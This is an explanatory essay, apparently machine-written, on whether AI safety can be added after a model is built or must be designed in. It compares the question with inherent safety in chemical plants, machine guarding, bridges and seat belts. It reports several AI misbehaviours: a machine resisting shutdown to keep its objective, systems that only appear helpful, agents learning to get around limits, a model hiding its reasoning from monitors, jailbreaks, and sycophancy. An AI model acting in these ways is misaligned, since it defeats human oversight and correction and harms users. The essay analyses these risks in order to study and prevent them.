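| Mechanism | Impossible later? | More expensive later? | Easily undone? |
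|---|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | No | No | Yes, if people can download the model |
| Refusal training | No | Not usually, but careless training damages reasoning | Yes, by fine-tuning |
| Missing knowledge | No reliable method yet | Yes, if the developer repeats pretraining | Yes, if the developer used unlearning |
| Readable reasoning | Perhaps, if the model can work without writing | Yes, if the developer has to change the architecture | Further training can weaken it |

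The argument hardly applies to filters on hosted models, which developers can add, replace or retrain after release. It is much stronger for safety that depends on a model lacking certain knowledge, because fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge much faster than it teaches a model something it never knew.

Readable reasoning is the safety property that is hardest to add later. Extra training can recover some lost monitorability, but it doesn't remove a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Yet developers got this property by accident, so the argument only supports trying not to lose it.

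### What you don't have can't leak

The chemical industry has a well-developed version of the argument. In 1974, a leak at a plant in Flixborough, England, caused one of the worst vapor cloud explosions on record. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that plants of this type held large amounts of hot, flammable liquid because each pass through the reactor converted only a little of the raw material and the rest went around again. The low conversion made these plants inefficient as well as dangerous. If each pass converts 5% of the material (an invented figure), the plant has to pump 20 tons through the reactor for every ton it converts. At 20%, it pumps only five tons and can use smaller equipment.

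Trevor Kletz of the British chemical company ICI had drawn the general lesson in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak." According to CEP (2012), a magazine for chemical engineers, Kletz asked whether plants needed so much hazardous material, or such high temperatures and pressures. Engineers now call this approach inherently safer design. They can use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that less can go wrong. AIChE, which publishes the magazine, sees the same idea in much older choices, such as building a village on high ground instead of behind a dike.

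CEP sorts safety measures into four categories. Inherent measures remove or greatly reduce the hazard. Passive measures limit the harm without any device having to operate, active ones depend on equipment such as alarms and sprinklers, and procedural ones depend on people following rules. Kletz illustrates the difference with fire. Somebody or something has to turn on a water spray, and the valves may not open. Insulation works without being switched on, but it can fall off, or workers may remove it for maintenance and forget to replace it. A plant that uses a material that doesn't burn needs neither the spray nor the insulation.

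Machine designers follow a similar order of preference. Under the international standard ISO 12100, they first remove hazards through design, then guard against those that remain, and finally warn users about whatever the guards don't cover. Earlier measures depend less on equipment working and people behaving as expected.

An inherent measure is also hard to undo because, according to CEP, it is so basic to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. CEP adds that the resulting plants are often simpler and cheaper. But it recommends using all four categories of measures, and does not claim that inherent ones are enough by themselves.

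Early design choices determine some safety properties. A water-cooled nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, about 6% of full power at first. With the right layout, rising hot water and sinking cold water carry this heat away without pumps. At Three Mile Island, the American plant that had a serious accident in 1979, the core was only slightly below the steam generators, and loops in the pipes trapped steam that blocked the flow. Kletz reports that better layouts can remove heat equal to 25% of full power this way, about four times what is needed just after a shutdown. The owner of a finished plant can add emergency pumps, but the added cooling then depends on those pumps working.

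Inherent safety can sometimes be retrofitted, however. In 1984, toxic methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant made the chemical as an intermediate step in production and stored it for convenience. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* says that if the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst possible leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank. Within a year of the leak, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of similar chemicals at plants that were already running.

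CEP says the best opportunities come early in research and development, but it is "never too late" to look for others. It also warns that reducing one hazard may increase another. Sometimes a hazard can't be removed because it is also what makes the product useful, as with the flammability of gasoline. AI developers face the same problem with some biological knowledge.

### From afterthought to forethought guarding

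Early US factory laws mostly made factory owners responsible for guarding machines that someone else had designed. In the 1940s, the American Standards Association published a code for the belts, shafts and gears that drive machines. According to McVittie, it required manufacturers to provide "forethought" guarding, planned from the start instead of added later.

Even with the code, employers still had to retrofit guards on older machines. Requiring both safer new designs and retrofits makes sense when machines last for decades, because a rule that covered only new designs would leave workers at old machines unprotected for most of their careers.

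A code also covers only the hazards its writers think of. Machines caused 4,908 compensated injuries in Illinois manufacturing in 1949, about a fifth of the total. McVittie notes that little attention had been given to where machines were placed, how workers could stop them in an emergency, or how the controls were arranged.

### Bridges and seat belts

The best-known AI version of the argument compares AI systems with bridges. It appears in a 2019 episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind’s plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, an interview with Kohli, who led research on robust AI at DeepMind. The episode's introduction (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) points out that construction companies don't rely on a few "bridge not falling down engineers" to keep a bridge standing, because staying up is part of what makes it a bridge. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, raised the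 comparison and Kohli agreed with it, though people often credit it to Kohli.

Kohli's example was a seat belt. A driver who travels one kilometer without a belt will almost certainly arrive, but one who drives around the world may not. If the chance of a crash is one in 100,000 per kilometer (an invented figure), the chance over 40,000 kilometers is about 33%. Kohli concluded that safety makes a long journey possible and shouldn't be thought of as a tax. Small risks at each step also add up for an agent that works for weeks without supervision.

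But a mechanic can add a seat belt to an old car without redesigning the engine. The example therefore supports the claim that safety can be worth its drawbacks, but not the claim that it has to be designed in from the start.

The Future of Humanity Institute quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as calling aligning AI with human values an intrinsic part of the field, much as containment is for nuclear fusion. A fusion reactor that can't contain its fuel produces no power, so its designers can't leave containment for later. If the same is true of AI, the term "AI safety research" may be redundant. Wiblin and Harris report that Russell has suggested retiring it.

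Both comparisons depend on the unsafe product also being useless. Paul Christiano questioned this in a reply to Kohli, reproduced in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019). He agreed that getting AI systems to do what people want is closely linked to making them capable. But the failures that would ruin a product soon after launch may not be the ones that do the most harm in the long run. A system that misunderstands its instructions won't sell, so companies will work on that problem anyway. Christiano worried more about a system that understands what a person wants but isn't trying to help. Such a system could sell well for years, because its behavior might look the same as a helpful system's until their aims led to different actions.

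Bridge builders can also estimate the heaviest traffic and strongest wind a bridge must withstand, then add a margin. Kohli told Wiblin that a developer can verify only what it can specify, and that a set of examples describes a task incompletely. Russell, too, has noted that bridges differ from AI systems because they don't think.

### Machines that are uncertain about human aims

Russell's own proposal would change the objective of AI systems. In what he calls the standard model of AI, a person gives the machine a fixed objective, which it pursues as well as it can. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a very capable machine may destroy that thing while doing exactly what it was built to do. Russell calls this "simply bad engineering" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*.

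Russell argues that an off switch wouldn't solve the problem because a superintelligent machine would know that it can't achieve its objective once somebody turns it off. It would try to prevent that, even if nobody had given it a desire to survive. This is the clearest case for the argument's second premise, since the machine would treat the added restriction as an obstacle.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes a different model, in which the machine is uncertain about the true objective. In Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, the machine's only purpose is to satisfy human preferences. It doesn't know at first what they are and learns about them mainly by observing what people do.

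A simple case shows why uncertainty could make a machine accept an off switch. Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to its user is $U$, which the machine doesn't know. It can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action and let the user switch it off. If the user always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when $U$ is positive, so the expected value of proposing it is

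$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without asking. Suppose the action has an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 20. Acting immediately is worth 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). Letting the user decide is worth 8, because the user blocks the bad outcome. A machine that is certain the action is worth 10 points gets 10 either way, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch alone. If asking takes any time, it will act without asking.

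The result depends on the user's judgment. If the user decides wrongly in a share $e$ of cases, proposing the action is worth $8 - 12e$. When the user is wrong more than a third of the time, the machine does better by acting without permission. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) lists people's imperfect rationality among the problems that still need work, along with what machines should do when many people want different things.

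In the same talk, Russell called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it assumes that safety researchers have to fix a system after somebody delivers it finished. Russell compared this to making an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. The alternative is to build systems that are "safe by construction", with mathematical guarantees. Russell also imagined an aviation industry that had bred larger and larger birds until they could carry passengers, and then complained that regulators wanted proof the birds wouldn't eat anyone. In Russell's view, AI companies can't give strong assurances about their systems because of the technology they chose, and regulators shouldn't have to lower their standards to suit it.

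Nobody yet knows how much capability, if any, an AI system would lose by using Russell's design. Researchers had scaled the design up to a Minecraft assistant that works out what a player is trying to build and helps, but Russell said it was still "some distance" from replacing ChatGPT. Language models have become much more capable since then, so a replacement would have more to match. Russell has argued that customers would pay more for an assistant that learned their preferences well, in which case the safety tax could be negative. No experiment has compared his design with language models at equal cost.

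Ordinary training can also produce some of the desired behavior. Plaut's agent learned to ask for a missing drug dose, which shows that developers can teach a finished model to ask before acting. This result doesn't show that the agent was uncertain about its objective in Russell's sense, or that it would accept being switched off.

Even a better design may struggle to find buyers. Kletz describes Higee, a compact rotating machine that separates liquids and could halve the cost of distillation equipment. It was also safer, because it held less hazardous material. Hardly any company used it for distillation. The equipment was a small part of each project's budget, and managers feared that an unfamiliar machine would delay the whole plant. If distillation equipment is $10 million of a $100 million project (invented figures), Higee saves $5 million, but a 10% chance of a $60 million delay would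 more than cancel the saving. Kletz suggested that the company as a whole should pay for the first few units and bear the risk. An AI company asked to abandon language models would face the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Additions that worked

Factory history gives many counterexamples to the second premise. Companies protected workers' hands by adding enclosures, gates and light curtains to presses that had been designed without them. This worked because the hazard was in a known place, so the devices didn't have to make the ram harmless as long as they reliably kept fingers away from it.

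Filters on hosted AI models work in much the same way when the danger is a recognizable subject such as nerve agents, but there is no single place to put a safeguard against a general tendency to deceive.

The transfer experiments by Shang and colleagues also weaken the second premise. They suggest that a later addition can supply some of what early training provides, though in a weaker form.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for stronger incentives to use them. The problem in these incidents was that companies hadn't added the available protection, and a new architecture would not have solved that problem.

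### Hazards that nobody foresaw

Developers can design against only the hazards they have anticipated. The Singapore Consensus describes chatbots that learned to agree with users because people had rewarded agreeable answers, and links this behavior to mental health crises and suicides. It also reports that new models abruptly increased the number of real-world security flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A company that chose its training data a year earlier might not have expected either problem, and until it trained another model, it could respond only by adding safeguards to the one it had.

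An early choice can also be a mistake, and correcting it may take a long time. Suppose a design measure costs $D$, and there is a probability $q$ that it turns out to be wrong and costs $M$ to reverse. Without the measure, there is a probability $p$ that the developer will need a retrofit costing $R$. Designing the measure in is cheaper on average if

$$D + qM < pR$$

Suppose a company can filter a dangerous subject out of its training data for $1 million, with a 10% chance that the filter deletes too much and restoring the lost knowledge costs another $5 million. Filtering then costs $1.5 million on average. If the company doesn't filter and later needs a model without the knowledge, it will have to repeat pretraining for $100 million. With these invented figures, the company should filter even if the chance of needing such a model is only 2%, because not filtering would then cost $2 million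 on average.

Suppose that a filter around the finished model would give enough protection and cost $2 million. Even if the chance of needing it is 50%, waiting costs $1 million on average, which is less than filtering the data. The case for early design therefore depends on whether a cheap later addition would protect well enough. It usually wouldn't for an open-weight model, because users could remove it. The calculation also leaves out any harm done before the company notices the hazard, which would be a reason to act earlier.

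### A system that keeps learning

People may look for gaps in a power press's guard, as German metalworkers did when they plugged spare keys into door switches, but the press itself doesn't change to get around the guard. AI developers face people who search for jailbreaks on a huge scale. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

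Training can also change the model. If reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and a limit sometimes prevents it from finishing, the agent may learn ways around the limit. A more capable agent can find more of them, so a retrofit that works on today's models may fail on later ones, for the reason Russell gives about off switches.

But learning can also undo safety that a developer designed in. A chemical plant that stores no methyl isocyanate will stay that way unless somebody changes the process. Language models are trained further after pretraining, and every stage changes the parameters that earlier stages set. GPT-6 Astra's control over its own reasoning, which makes monitoring harder, increased during reinforcement learning. Users of open-weight models can also train them further. An early safety measure is therefore less permanent in an AI system than in a chemical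 plant, and the developer has to test for it again after each stage.

### The promise and cost of starting at pretraining

The Singapore Consensus describes changes to pretraining data as an effective way to limit knowledge that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and as the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. It cites the Deep Ignorance result that filtering made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as post-training methods did. By contrast, it notes that outside testers have used several hundred steps of fine-tuning to overcome the leading methods for making unlearning permanent.

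The report also describes pretraining experiments as expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. A team can test a new filter on a finished model the same day, but has to train a model to see the effect of different data. Filters for pretraining data must also handle text in many languages. Researchers don't yet know which capabilities data filtering can prevent, or how to apply it well at the largest scale. The report accepts that safe design will always involve some trade-off with useful capabilities.

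The paper recommends combining early design with evaluation before release, controls afterward, and preparation for the failures that get through. In 2026 the researchers made preparing for failures, which they call societal resilience, a separate priority because prevention had shown gaps.

One of the report's proposals would reduce the cost of starting early by having companies share the filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons, since no developer benefits from training on either. If a good filter costs $10 million to develop and ten companies share it (invented figures), each pays $1 million, and none gains an advantage by leaving it out to save money. But they would also share its errors. If the filter wrongly deleted a useful part of virology, all ten companies' models would lack that knowledge.
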